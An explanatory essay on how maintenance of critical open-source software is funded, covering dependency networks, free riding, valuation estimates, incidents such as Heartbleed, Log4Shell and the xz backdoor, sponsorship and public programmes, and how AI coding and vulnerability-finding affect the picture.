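# Funding critical open-source software as AI automates parts of development

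## Critical open-source software and who maintains it

Open-source software is software whose licence lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute the code without payment. Most people use it all day without knowingly choosing it. In *Roads and Bridges*, a Ford Foundation report on the people who maintain this code, Nadia Eghbal pointed out that phones, news sites, medical records and banks all run on it. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) cites estimates that 80% to 90% of commercial software relies on open-source components. Some of these components are critical projects, meaning that a failure in one would harm many systems that depend on it, directly or through other components. A fair number of critical projects are maintained by only a few people, or by one.

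People have worried for more than a decade about who should pay those maintainers. AI has reopened the question because it can now write code that companies used to take from shared projects, and can search those projects for security flaws. Some people expect this to cut maintainers off from the users who used to pay them. Others think companies will stop sharing code once they can cheaply generate their own. A more hopeful group thinks well-tested shared components matter more when so much new code is being built on them.

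### What a web application rests on

The developer of a dental clinic's booking site writes perhaps a few thousand lines of code specific to the clinic, such as its opening hours, which dentist does root canals, and the wording of reminders. Strangers wrote nearly all the other code the site depends on. The developer writes in the Python language, stores appointments in the PostgreSQL database, and runs the site on the Linux operating system, all of which are open source. When a patient opens the site, a web server such as nginx responds and encrypts the connection with OpenSSL, a library (a bundle of ready-made code) for secure communication. Apache and lighttpd, two other popular web servers, also used OpenSSL for this, according to *Open Source software is the worst kind except for all of the others* (2014), a post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice.

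A dependency is a component that other software needs to run. Developers mostly get dependencies from a package registry, a public download service such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript or Maven Central for Java. Suppose the clinic wants to send reminders through a phone company's messaging service. The developer installs `requests`, a popular Python package for exchanging data over the web. This package needs four others. One manages connections, one holds the list of security certificates to trust, one handles web addresses in non-Latin scripts and one works out how text is encoded. These four are indirect dependencies, and they are installed automatically along with `requests`. The clinic's manager has never heard of them, and the developer may not have either.

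All of this code needs upkeep after its first release, because a new version of Python may break something or a researcher may find a security hole. Maintainers do this work by reviewing other people's changes, fixing faults and publishing new versions. Some do it as part of a job at a large company and some in the evenings. Many bigger projects also have a foundation, a non-profit that holds money or trademarks or employs staff for them. Foundations vary widely in size. The Linux Foundation has roughly 1,500 member companies (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026, *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*), while the foundation behind OpenSSL had one full-time developer in 2014.

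Not every package matters equally, and the differences are extreme. Tsakpinis and colleagues took a copy of PyPI in February 2026, with 718,750 packages and about 2.07 million dependencies between them. They gave packages a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on recent activity in each project's code repository, and then calculated what would happen across the registry if a package's score rose to 10 or fell to 0. In their model the impact of a package *p* is

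E(p) = Δm(p) × n(p)

where Δm(p) is the change in its score and n(p) is the number of packages that need it, directly or indirectly, counting itself. Just 730 packages, 0.1% of the registry, accounted for about 80% of the total impact. The researchers also drew 10,000 random sets of the same size, and none came anywhere near that. The model treats an abandoned student project and a bank's payment library as equally important users, so the 80% is a fact about the shape of the network and only a loose guide to damage in the world.

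### Why free riding is easy

Copying software costs almost nothing, and OpenSSL works just as well for the clinic when a million other sites use it too. Economists call such a good non-rivalrous. A good is non-excludable if nobody can prevent others from using it. A public good has both properties, according to the usual definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, which gives national defence as the standard example.

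Open-source software is non-excludable mostly because of its licence. The first criterion in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) rules out any licence that requires a royalty, or that stops people from selling or giving away the software as part of a larger package. A maintainer can charge for a copy, but the buyer may then give copies to anyone else for free.

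That makes free riding, using a shared component without contributing to its upkeep, the obvious choice for each user taken alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example about a radio station that also applies to software, with larger sums. Suppose two companies each get $100,000 of benefit from a library whose upkeep costs $150,000. If they split the cost, each ends up $25,000 ahead. If one pays all of it, that company loses $50,000 while the other gains $100,000. Each is therefore better off not paying, whatever the other does. So neither pays, the library goes without upkeep, and both end up worse off than if they had shared the cost.

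A company that got $200,000 of benefit, though, could pay the whole bill alone and still gain more than it spent. A very large user is roughly in this position.

Open-source code is a public good, but maintainers' time is rivalrous, since an hour spent on one company's bug is an hour nobody else gets. Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, wrote in an April 2014 essay stored by Zeus News that OpenSSL's foundation sold its developers' time at $250 an hour. It had about $100,000 of signed contracts that it could not start because none of the few people qualified to do the work was free. Nearly all of those contracts paid for specific deliverables, which left out code review, release management and most other upkeep.

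### What open source would cost to replace

Open-source software is hard to value because its price is zero and nobody counts the copies. The best-known attempt is a 2024 working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software*, by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School. It combined a census of the open-source code inside companies' products with scans of the code on companies' websites by a service called BuiltWith, according to The Decoder's summary. BuiltWith covers about 9 million sites, and only 18 packages appeared in both sources, according to the blog post *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*.

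"The Value of Open Source Software" estimates the value of widely used open-source packages in two ways. The supply-side value, $4.15 billion, is what it would cost to write every package once. To calculate it, the paper counts lines of code, converts them to hours of programming with a standard model called COCOMO II, and prices the hours at market wages. The demand-side value multiplies each package's cost by the number of companies that use it, as if every company had to write its own copy. It comes to $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times the supply-side value. The demand-side estimate is sensitive to assumptions, and Wladawsky-Berger gives its range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The paper also found that about 3,000 developers, 5% of the total, had produced 96% of the demand-side value.

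The larger number, $8.8 trillion, is often quoted and easy to misread. Nobody could collect that much for open-source software, since the world spent only about $3.4 trillion on software of every kind in 2020. Without open source, most companies would buy something like OpenSSL from a firm that had written it once and sold it many times, rather than write their own. Chad Whitacre (2024), then at the software company Sentry, made this objection in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* and pointed to an appendix in the original paper that tries this scenario and gets only $177 million. He took this to mean that companies would spend almost nothing extra in a world without open source. That seems too strong, because as a one-off sum, $177 million is less than a twentieth of the cost of writing the packages even once, so it would hardly keep a seller in business. But he is right that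 the $8.8 trillion is a replacement cost, which measures the duplicated work companies avoid by sharing, on the assumption that they would otherwise share nothing.

Both figures exclude operating systems, including Linux. They also exclude maintenance and non-technical labour, an omission that *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) lists among the limits of counting lines of code. This is a large gap for questions of funding, because the code already exists and people to maintain it are scarce. If AI halved the cost of writing code, the $8.8 trillion replacement cost would also halve, but the software would be just as useful.

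### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

On 7 April 2014 the OpenSSL project announced a flaw soon known as Heartbleed. OpenSSL let one computer keep a connection alive by sending another a short message and getting it back. The code didn't check that the message was as long as the sender said it was. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, as Communications of the ACM explained. That would often be junk, but it could include the private keys that protect a site's traffic. One researcher extracted a key with 100,000 requests.

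MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* counted 11 OpenSSL developers, most of them volunteers, and $2,000 in donations to the project over the previous year. ACM Queue calculated that $2,000 would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. In the week or so after the announcement, about 200 people sent donations, mostly of $5 or $10, totaling about $9,000. Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time people.

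It's less clear that money would have caught this bug. The OpenSSL team had reviewed the change, and large companies with plenty of security staff used the code for two years before Google and the security firm Codenomicon found it. Marquess wrote in his Zeus News essay that the real mystery was why this hadn't happened more often.

The problem with Log4Shell, in December 2021, was that organisations didn't know what software they were running. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a Java library that records what a program is doing. It let attackers run their own code on a server, often just by sending it text that it would log. Google (2021) first counted 35,863 packages on Maven Central, over 8% of the registry, that depended on the affected code. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Google later revised this to just over 17,000, about 4%, by counting only packages that used Log4j's core module.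 Security Affairs reported in *More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j flaw, Google warns* that only about 7,000 of the packages in the first count used Log4j directly. The rest depended on it through other packages, sometimes many layers down, so each layer may have to release a new version before the next can use the fix.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that reviewed the Log4j flaw, said developers had built the software into millions of systems. One federal department spent 33,000 hours responding, about a year's work for 16 people. Attackers exploited the flaw less than experts had predicted, but the board expected it to persist for years or even decades, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

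The attacker behind the 2024 xz backdoor gained control of the project from an exhausted volunteer. Lasse Collin had maintained xz Utils, a set of compression tools that comes with most Linux systems, largely alone and without pay. In 2022 he told the project's mailing list that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Several accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been submitting useful work, and Collin gradually handed over more control. In early 2024 Jia Tan published versions with hidden code that would have let an attacker take over servers through their remote login service. Before most Linux systems had picked up these versions, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long and traced the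 delay to xz.

Collin's position is not rare. Of the 730 Python packages that Tsakpinis and colleagues selected, 311 (42.6%) count as having a single maintainer. The count is rough because they assumed one maintainer for any repository under a personal account, which misses helpers. For repositories under an organisation's account, they counted every listed member, which must include many people who never touch the package. Nearly all of the 730 packages give some contact information, but only a third link to a donation page.

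### Where AI comes in

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps on a user's instructions. By late 2026 the best agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and an agent can build something like the clinic's booking site from a written description, choosing and installing dependencies as it goes. Writing code is only part of the cost of using it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that open-source code was already free, but someone still had to choose it, adapt it, verify it and keep it working. A large part of the dispute is over how much agents lower the cost of those steps.

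AI systems also find flaws in code that people have relied on for years, including OpenSSL. On 27 January 2026 the project announced twelve vulnerabilities that its maintainers had not known about. The security company Aisle says its AI system discovered all twelve, in a post that Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes approvingly. Aisle also claims credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received a 2025 number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One of the twelve was a moderately severe fault in how the library checks files that store keys and certificates. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two Aisle researchers and a third finder from elsewhere with discovering it, and lists Tomáš Mráz as the developer of the fix. Maintainers have to check each vulnerability report, repair the flaw and release the fix.

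## How maintenance is paid for

Money reaches open-source projects in five main ways. Companies let employees work on a project during paid hours, and they pay membership fees to foundations. Companies and individuals also sponsor maintainers directly. Some projects sell support or a hosted version of their software, and a few governments now pay for maintenance.

### Employees' time

Wages are by far the largest source of funding for maintenance. A company that depends on Linux or PostgreSQL may hire engineers who know the project well and let them spend some or all of their time improving it. The company gets the repairs and features it needs, and someone on staff who understands the code. The employer chooses the work, so a problem that only affects other users can wait a long time. If the company loses interest in the project, the engineer moves to other work.

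The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much organisations contribute to open-source software. The researchers came from Harvard and other universities, the Linux Foundation, and GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. They ran a survey from June to October 2024, mainly through the Linux Foundation's and GitHub's own channels, and got 501 responses. Only 159 organisations gave enough detail to calculate a contribution. Together they contributed about $1.7 billion a year, 86% of it in employees' time and 14% in cash.

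Few organisations track those hours, so the researchers estimated them:

value of labour = employees working on open source × share of their time × 1,920 hours × $45

This calculation uses 1,920 hours for a full working year and an assumed worldwide average developer wage of $45 an hour. On that basis, the labour contributed by the 112 organisations that answered these questions was worth $1.45 billion. The median was $345,600, equivalent to four full-time developers, but a single organisation accounted for $622 million. The survey also asked directly for hours, and the 47 organisations that answered that question, which were presumably much smaller on the whole, contributed labour worth just $9.1 million. But most of the $1.45 billion comes from rough guesses by a few very large employers about their own headcount.

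Scaling this up to the world was harder, because the survey had attracted unusually keen contributors. Simple multiplication gave $225 billion a year, roughly what all software developers in the United States earn. So Boysel and colleagues looked at commits (saved changes to code) in public GitHub projects over one year and matched them to employers by email address. They settled on 21,399 contributing organisations, using a threshold of five commits a year. Then they drew 10,000 random samples of that size from the survey answers, weighted to match the commit data's mix of large and small contributors. They also assumed 10% of the organisations gave cash. They estimated a total of $7.7 billion a year, with a range of $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion under other assumptions about wages and the number of organisations.

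I'd treat that as an order of magnitude.

Matching by email address misses anyone who commits from a personal account, and fewer than a third of the responding organisations require staff to use a work account. However, $7.7 billion at $45 an hour implies one commit for every 21 paid hours, which is believable for people who also review and discuss code. Cash probably makes up less than 14% of the $7.7 billion, so the cash total of over $1 billion implied by the 86% is probably too high. Of the 159 usable responses, 133 included cash, but the extrapolation assumes that only one organisation in ten gives any.

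Not all of this labour goes into upkeep, either. Respondents mentioned new features about as often as general maintenance, and security audits much less often. They contributed most to projects they managed themselves, ahead of outside projects that their software depended on. Companies must therefore be putting much of the $7.7 billion into developing their own software in public.

### Foundation membership fees

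*Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) breaks down $162 million of the cash reported in the same survey. Contractors, who do much the same job as employees for whoever hires them, received 57%. Foundations, projects and communities received 37%, and individual maintainers received 4%, or about $6.5 million.

Foundations on their own got 16%, mostly in membership fees, according to *Opinionated summary of the 2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, a critical reading by someone who works on grants at FOSS United, an Indian open-source group. A member company usually gets some say in the foundation's committees, along with publicity and shared services such as legal help and servers. The foundation's board and staff decide how to spend the money. Companies in the survey said they mostly joined foundations that supported projects they used.

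Money given to a foundation can run out before it reaches a maintainer. Grams, in *Who's paying the maintainers?*, reports that only 3% of more than 400 maintainers surveyed in mid-2024 had any income from a foundation. The survey was run by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers. Foundations have other expenses, and some are growing quickly. According to Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026), the Python Software Foundation's spending on Amazon's cloud service rose about 69% in a year, partly because people and automated tools were installing more packages.

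### Direct sponsorship

A sponsor gives a maintainer money without buying a product, though the maintainer may offer a small perk in return. Sponsors choose whom to support and how much money to give, and the maintainer decides how to spend it. The best-known service for this is GitHub Sponsors, which started in 2019 and takes monthly or one-off payments.

By July 2026, GitHub Sponsors had passed on more than $100 million from over 280,000 sponsors to over 70,000 maintainers and organisations, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. The first $10 million took nearly two years, and the latest took five months. The total averages about $1,400 per recipient over seven years. Some receive far more, including Caleb Porzio, who quit his job to work full time on his web tools Livewire and Alpine.js. In 2022, companies supplied nearly 40% of the money, and their average sponsorship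 was almost 15 times as large as an individual's.

Outside researchers have found GitHub Sponsors hard to study because GitHub offers no bulk download of sponsorships. Hiltz and Ghaleb (2026), in *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships*, built a tool that starts with accounts open to sponsorship, looks up who sponsors them, adds any new accounts to a queue and repeats. It has run since September 2025, and the researchers plan to publish a snapshot every quarter. Their first sample, from a 72-hour run, covers 49,148 accounts in 144 countries. Of these, 40,549 only gave money, 7,343 only received it and 1,256 did both, which works out to about five sponsors for every recipient.

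The paper also reports growth of 232% since June 2022, from 14,892 "sponsorable" accounts to 49,148. That comparison looks wrong, because the 49,148 in the results table includes accounts that only give money. GitHub's payment totals are a better guide to growth.

Sponsorship amounts are private, so it is hard to tell how unequally the money is spread. Hiltz and Ghaleb's tool can only estimate a maintainer's minimum income, by multiplying their cheapest sponsorship level by their number of sponsors, and it misses many one-off gifts. The researchers' sample therefore shows that few accounts receive any money, but not how much of the total goes to the most popular ones. The United States had 7,910 of the accounts, nearly a third of those whose country they could identify.

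Sponsors tend to reward visibility and can cancel at any time. Their money may not lead to much extra work either. Tsakpinis and colleagues cite research in which donations did not consistently lead to more development, while Hiltz and Ghaleb cite a study that found sponsored developers were more active. That correlation could easily arise because active developers attract sponsors.

### Sentry's million dollars

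Sentry, which sells an error-tracking service for software, publishes its open-source budget every year. It gave about $155,000 in 2021, $500,000 in 2023 and $750,000 in both 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (Miricioiu, 2026) announced a rise to $1,000,000. The table combines Linuxiac's breakdown with the previous year's from *Another year, another $750,000 to Open Source maintainers* (Whitacre, 2026).

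| Where the money went | 2025 budget | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| thanks.dev | $375,000 | $495,000 |
| Foundations and similar organisations | $218,750 | $305,000 |
| ecosyste.ms Funds | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| GitHub Sponsors | $50,000 | not listed |
| Projects chosen by Sentry's Syntax team | not listed | $100,000 |

The listed amounts for 2025 fall about $31,000 short of the full budget.

Thanks.dev identifies the dependencies a company uses and divides the company's money among their maintainers. Ecosyste.ms Funds supports widely used packages in a given programming language, whether or not Sentry uses them. Together, the two services distribute nearly 60% of the 2026 budget, so Sentry doesn't have to pick hundreds of recipients by hand. Sentry also worked with researchers at the Software Stewardship Lab to find and pay maintainers of "phantom dependencies", components that it uses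 indirectly but that the usual scanning tools may overlook.

The Python Software Foundation received the most of any foundation, $60,000, up from $16,750 a year earlier. The PHP Foundation got $45,000, and Ruby Central and the Django Software Foundation got $40,000 each. The Syntax team gave smaller amounts, such as $5,000 each to the video tool FFmpeg and the design program FreeCAD.

Sentry also founded the Open Source Pledge, whose members promise to pay maintainers or foundations at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Sentry has 132 developers and pays $7,576 for each, nearly four times the minimum, according to Open Source Pledge's *Member Companies*. In October 2022, it reported paying $2,002 per developer. Sentry's *We Just Gave $750,000 to Open Source Maintainers* (2024) put annual revenue at more than $100 million, so that year's gift was less than 1% of revenue.

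Few companies have joined the Open Source Pledge. Its membership page lists 37, which together employ about 800 developers and paid $4.6 million in the past year. Four of them (Sentry, Posit, HeroDevs and CodeRabbit) gave about two-thirds of that. The Pledge relies on companies' own reports and does not audit them.

None of the largest technology companies has joined the Pledge. One with 50,000 developers would owe at least $100 million a year, as much as GitHub Sponsors has ever distributed. When Sentry announced the Pledge, it complained that people at such companies often had "a laundry list of excuses" for not paying maintainers. The complaint is a little unfair, because some of these companies employ many open-source developers and the Pledge counts only payments. But payments let independent maintainers choose what to work on, rather than working on what an employer needs.

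### Paid support and hosted versions

Some projects sell expert help, guaranteed response times or features that customers need. OpenSSL's foundation did this before Heartbleed, and its unfilled contracts showed that selling a few experts' time can leave them less for ordinary upkeep. Business customers can also pay Tidelift, which pays maintainers to look after their packages. In Tidelift's 2024 survey, 19% of maintainers had income from the company, but about 30% of respondents were its own partners, so the share among maintainers in general is surely much lower.

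A company usually earns more from a hosted version, which it runs on its own servers and charges customers to use, so they don't have to install or update anything. Sentry grew this way from an open-source side project begun in 2008, and by 2024 more than 100,000 organisations were using its hosted service. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) points out that the company that owns the product controls its direction and typically employs the maintainers.

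An open-source licence lets a competitor host the same code and keep the revenue. Sentry dealt with this by moving its main product to what it calls Fair Source. Anyone can read and change the code, but nobody may use it to run a competing service until a set period has passed and the code becomes open source. Sentry's *Open Source* page advertised one such licence as "Freedom without Free-riding". Because of the restriction on competitors, new versions don't meet the usual definition of open source, which allows commercial use by anyone.

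Venture capital for companies built around open-source software averages $9 billion a year across about 250 deals, according to *The State of Commercial Open Source 2025* (Boysel, Lavergne and Trifiro, 2025). This figure is hardly comparable with the $7.7 billion estimate for all organisations' contributions, because investors are buying a share of future profits and a few giant deals dominate the total. In 2024 the data company Databricks raised $9.5 billion and the AI company xAI raised $11 billion. Very little of this money is likely to go to libraries that neither company sells.

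### Public contracts in Germany

Germany has one of the most developed public programmes. Its economics ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, and in November 2024 this became the Sovereign Tech Agency, which now runs several programmes. The fund supports open components that are vital for developing other software or that enable digital networking, which it calls critical digital infrastructure. A project does not need a product, or the prospect of one, to qualify.

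The fund then agrees a contract with the project for specific packages of work. Contracts start at €50,000, have no upper limit and last 6 to 24 months, according to Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the agency. For curl, a data-transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations, the contract covered 122 known bugs and support for newer versions of the web's main protocol. Another contract paid for automation and clearer tools at RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby language, partly to spare its maintainers repetitive work. The fund's portfolio had reached 187 projects by 2026. If each had received only the minimum, the total would be about €9.4 million, but the real figure is presumably much higher.

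The agency sometimes funds very specific work. Under a contract announced in October 2026, it is paying €115,000 to the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, to study whether maintainers need to fix every security flaw in private. OpenJS Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS* lists four parts: tools for sorting flaws by risk, a controlled trial, analysis of the results and public guidance. The trial will use Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The researchers will first test their sorting method without changing how anyone handles flaws. They will then compare how long fixes take in public and in private. Maintainers will make the final decision on each case.

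Contracts like these suit work that someone can describe in advance. Much maintenance means handling whatever comes up that week, and it continues after the two years end. The Sovereign Tech Agency has tried to cover this work with a fellowship that pays maintainers directly, but it supported only six people in 2025, according to the agency's *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship*. In Tidelift's 2024 survey, only 1% of maintainers reported direct payments from a government or other public body.

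### How many maintainers are unpaid

Surveys disagree on how many maintainers are unpaid, mostly because they ask different questions. When Tidelift asked maintainers to choose one label for themselves, 60% chose "unpaid hobbyist". When it let them select all their sources of income, only 47% said they weren't paid, a share that has barely changed since 2021. Grams suggests that some of the hobbyists receive a little money, but too little to consider themselves even semi-professional. The 60% consists of 44% who would like to be paid and 16% who would not, according to *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*.

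The Sovereign Tech Fund surveyed 536 maintainers in spring 2024 while designing its fellowship. *What open source maintainers shared with us* (Swillus, 2024) reports that a third were unpaid and wanted to be paid, and about 30% earned something from the work but not enough to live on. The first figure excludes maintainers who are happy to work for free, though people often shorten it to "a third of maintainers are unpaid". The total unpaid share in that survey could therefore be higher and closer to Tidelift's. Respondents to both surveys chose to take part, and a survey about a paid fellowship probably attracts people who need money.

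In October, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* that almost half of all critical projects have only one or two maintainers, who earn little for the work.

### Components with no product attached

These channels tend to miss components like the package that detects text encoding for the dental clinic's booking site. No one would pay for a hosted version, and the clinic is unlikely to sponsor something it has never heard of. A large company might assign an engineer to it after a failure, but has little reason to keep one there once the fault is fixed. Services such as thanks.dev can find it in a list of dependencies, but they split the money between it and hundreds of others. A public contract could pay for a big repair if the package qualified and somebody had time to plan the work.

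This problem is worse for older components, because funders have little new to show for maintaining something that already works. One respondent to Boysel and colleagues' survey had created several popular tools and always struggled to pay for their upkeep: "Funding sources like to pay for new features but not closing issues". Participants at a workshop of researchers and industry professionals asked in *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026) what kind of funding could support long-term maintenance when its benefits are spread too widely to measure easily.

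Even very popular packages can have too few maintainers. Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, has about 15,000 add-on packages. To argue for the Open Source Pledge, the project gave examples from the ten most downloaded. Users of one were asking whether it was still maintained, another had a backlog of unanswered proposed changes, and others were looking for new maintainers.

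## Why companies pay for shared components

A company that needs a database or an encryption library first decides whether to use a shared component or build its own. If it uses the shared one, it then decides whether to help pay for the upkeep or free ride. People debating open-source funding often treat these as one decision. The first is usually easy, but it is harder to explain why a company would pay for upkeep, because one that pays nothing gets the same code.

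### Reuse or rebuild

Over a given number of years, the two options cost:

own cost = building cost + yearly upkeep × years

shared cost = integration cost + company's share of common upkeep × years

Integration means fitting the component into the company's own systems. The numbers below are invented, purely as an illustration, and cover five years.

| Choice | One-off cost | Yearly cost | Five-year total |
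|---|---|---|---|
| Build its own | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | $3,500,000 |
| Share and pay | $50,000 | $100,000 | $550,000 |
| Share and free ride | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

Sharing saves the company $2.95 million even if it pays its part of the upkeep. If the shared component also needs $300,000 of upkeep a year, the company could pay the whole bill and would spend $1.55 million in total, still far less than building its own. Of these figures, AI coding casts the most doubt on the $2 million building cost. Real comparisons are also messier, because a shared component rarely fits perfectly and its maintainers may take it in a direction the company dislikes.

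At Spotify, Erik Bernhardsson wrote Annoy, a tool for finding similar items in large collections. He guessed that about 50 other companies had the same problem, so he released the code, and Twitter and Instacart were among those that used it. In *Software companies buying software*, Bernhardsson (2026) argues that it is wasteful for 1,000 companies to build the same thing, but he thinks the usual way to avoid that waste is now to buy from a vendor. He thinks building in-house to save money makes sense only at a very large scale. Bernhardsson runs one of these vendors and admits that his argument may look self-serving.

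The alternative to open source is often buying proprietary software. *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution* (Boysel and Lawson, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 567 people who answered for their organisations in late 2025. Asked what they would do without open source, 53% said they would buy proprietary licences and 51% said they would write the code themselves, with respondents able to choose both. Respondents put the average cost of buying and integrating a replacement for critical infrastructure at $3.5 million.

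Using free software well still takes skill. Frank Nagle, one of the economists behind the $8.8 trillion estimate, studied more than 1,500 US companies from 2000 to 2009. Those that produced information technology or used it heavily became more productive as soon as they used more open source, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods*. Other companies saw no gain in the first year and only small gains later. The cost of integrating open source can therefore be substantial for a company with few programmers, but it is the same whether or not the company pays for upkeep.

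### Pay or free ride

In the example, a company that has already chosen the shared component saves $500,000 over five years by not paying. It gains from paying only if

G + R > C

where C is the cost of contributing, G is what the company gains from the extra upkeep its contribution makes possible, and R is whatever contributors get that free riders don't.

G is partly insurance. If the component collapsed for lack of upkeep, the company might have to build its own, at a cost of up to $3.5 million. That risk alone justifies spending $500,000 only if the money lowers the chance of collapse by about 14 percentage points or more. A reduction that large is plausible when three companies share the cost, since losing one would remove a third of the budget, but not when a component has a thousand users who are each expected to contribute a little. For most companies, then, most of the reason to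 pay has to come from R.

### Influence, forks and faster fixes

Companies that contribute can influence what a project does next. Of the contributors in Boysel and Lawson's survey, 84% said they succeeded in influencing a project's plans more than half the time. On average they also heard about important changes at least two months ahead, which is valuable to anyone whose product those changes would break. When a project doesn't plan to add something a company needs, the company often has to build a workaround. Respondents put the average cost of these workarounds at $670,000 a year, ranging from $146,000 at small organisations to $1.06 million at those with more than 5,000 employees.

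These are respondents' own estimates, and the Linux Foundation recruited many of the respondents through its members and subscribers. The 84% probably also includes many requests that maintainers were happy to accept anyway. When two companies want opposite things from a project, they can't both get what they want.

A company can instead keep a private fork, which is its own modified copy of the code that it doesn't share. Each time the project publishes a new version, someone at the company has to merge it with the private changes and check that everything still works. In the survey, 45% of organisations kept private forks. Boysel and Lawson give an average of 86 forks, each needing 60 hours of work per release cycle, which they multiply to get 5,160 hours, or $258,000 at $50 an hour. Small organisations had 7 forks and spent 147 hours on them in total, while the largest had 136 and spent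 11,152 hours.

If the project accepts a company's change, the company no longer has to maintain it alone. In a foreword to the survey report, Chris Aniszczyk of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation presents this as a way for firms to shift the burden of long-term maintenance, but it leaves the project's maintainers with more code to look after. The saving is also too small to fund much upkeep. At 60 hours and $50 an hour, one fork costs about $3,000 per release cycle, which is enough to justify submitting a patch but not spending $100,000 a year. Some forks are unavoidable, since the most common reasons for keeping one were custom features and integration with internal systems, and a project would have no use for many of those changes.

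When a company publishes its code, outsiders sometimes do work the company would otherwise have to do. In 2001 the newspaper company Knight Ridder began publishing the code of Cofax, the system that ran its papers' websites. Other newsrooms adopted it, and strangers sent in fixes and documentation, according to *What Open Source Taught Me About Building Innovation*, an essay by the leader of the team that built it. He would judge a release by how much duplicated maintenance it saves the next team as well as by its downloads. A company gains most from this outside help when it releases something other people need and can repair.

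Contributors may also get help sooner. Two-thirds of respondents (66%) said maintainers handled their bug reports and security problems faster after they began contributing, and respondents estimated an average gain of 10% in product development speed. However, other users' bugs have to wait longer unless the contributor's engineers add to the maintainers' hours.

### Learning and hiring

Nagle's second study tested whether companies benefit from what their engineers learn by contributing to Linux. An engineer who submits code gets comments from people who know the system far better, and she can use what she learns at work. Nagle matched a subset of the companies from his first study with the Linux Foundation's records of code contributions. He compared contributors with similar companies that only used open source, and followed the companies over time to allow for lasting differences between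 them.

*Learning by Contributing*, published in 2018, reports that contributors got up to 100% more productive value from their open-source software than free riders did. According to ITWeb, a 1% increase in open-source use was associated with about $436,410 of added value at a company that did not contribute and $872,820 at one that did.

The doubling is the top of a range, and the 2016 conference version of *Learning By Contributing* put the advantage at only 11%. Such a large difference suggests the estimate depends heavily on how the comparison is set up. Matching also can't remove differences that the data don't record. For example, a company that has just hired excellent engineers may contribute more and make better use of the software, even if contributing didn't cause the improvement.

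The benefit came mostly from writing code. Approving other people's code brought less, probably because the people who do it are already experts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Approving code is a large part of maintaining a project, but a company that wants to learn has good reason to send more changes and little reason to help review them.

Contributing can also help with recruitment, and 68% of respondents to the Linux Foundation survey said it made good people easier to hire and keep. The standard explanation comes from the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole (2002), who observed that outsiders can see who wrote each part of an open-source project, how hard the work was and how cleverly it was done. Programmers therefore have a reason to do the work well even if nobody pays them, and employers can judge them by it. There is some evidence that employers reward recognised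 contributors. *The Economics of Technology Sharing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) describes a study of 147 contributors to Apache, the web server project. Those who reached a high rank in its organisation earned 14% to 29% more, after the researchers allowed for fixed differences between individuals. The number of contributions made little difference to pay.

For an employer this cuts both ways, since rivals can also see who its best engineers are.

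Companies learn from open-source projects, and gain most of the reputational benefit, by doing the work themselves. A company that only gives money gets little or none of either, which helps explain why companies contribute much more in employees' time than in cash. Survey respondents valued the benefits of contributing code at 3.6 times the cost, and those of giving money at 2.4 times. Foundation membership rated highest, at 4.8 times, but the survey was run by a foundation that sells memberships, which may have biased the result.

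### Products sold alongside free software

The oldest explanation for large corporate contributions has more to do with demand for the company's own products than with the software's quality. Two products are complements if customers tend to want them together, as with printers and ink, so when one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. The programmer Joel Spolsky applied this to open source in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), writing that "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." To commoditise something is to push its price down to what it would be if many sellers offered interchangeable versions.

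In his account, IBM was becoming a consulting company. Customers who got their business software free would need just as much help installing it and would have more money left to pay for that help. Transmeta made processors, which are worth more when operating systems are cheap, so it employed Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Sun and HP sold computers. After their own desktop interfaces had not succeeded, both paid a firm called Ximian to work on GNOME, a desktop interface for Linux.

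It's easy to find a complement after the fact, and Spolsky admitted that one of his cases was shaky. Netscape released the code of its web browser, supposedly to help sell its server software, but Microsoft was already giving a browser away. He thought it more likely that Netscape's managers had gone along with their programmers. Sun didn't follow the advice consistently. It promoted Java, which lets the same program run on any manufacturer's computers and so makes Sun's hardware easier to replace.

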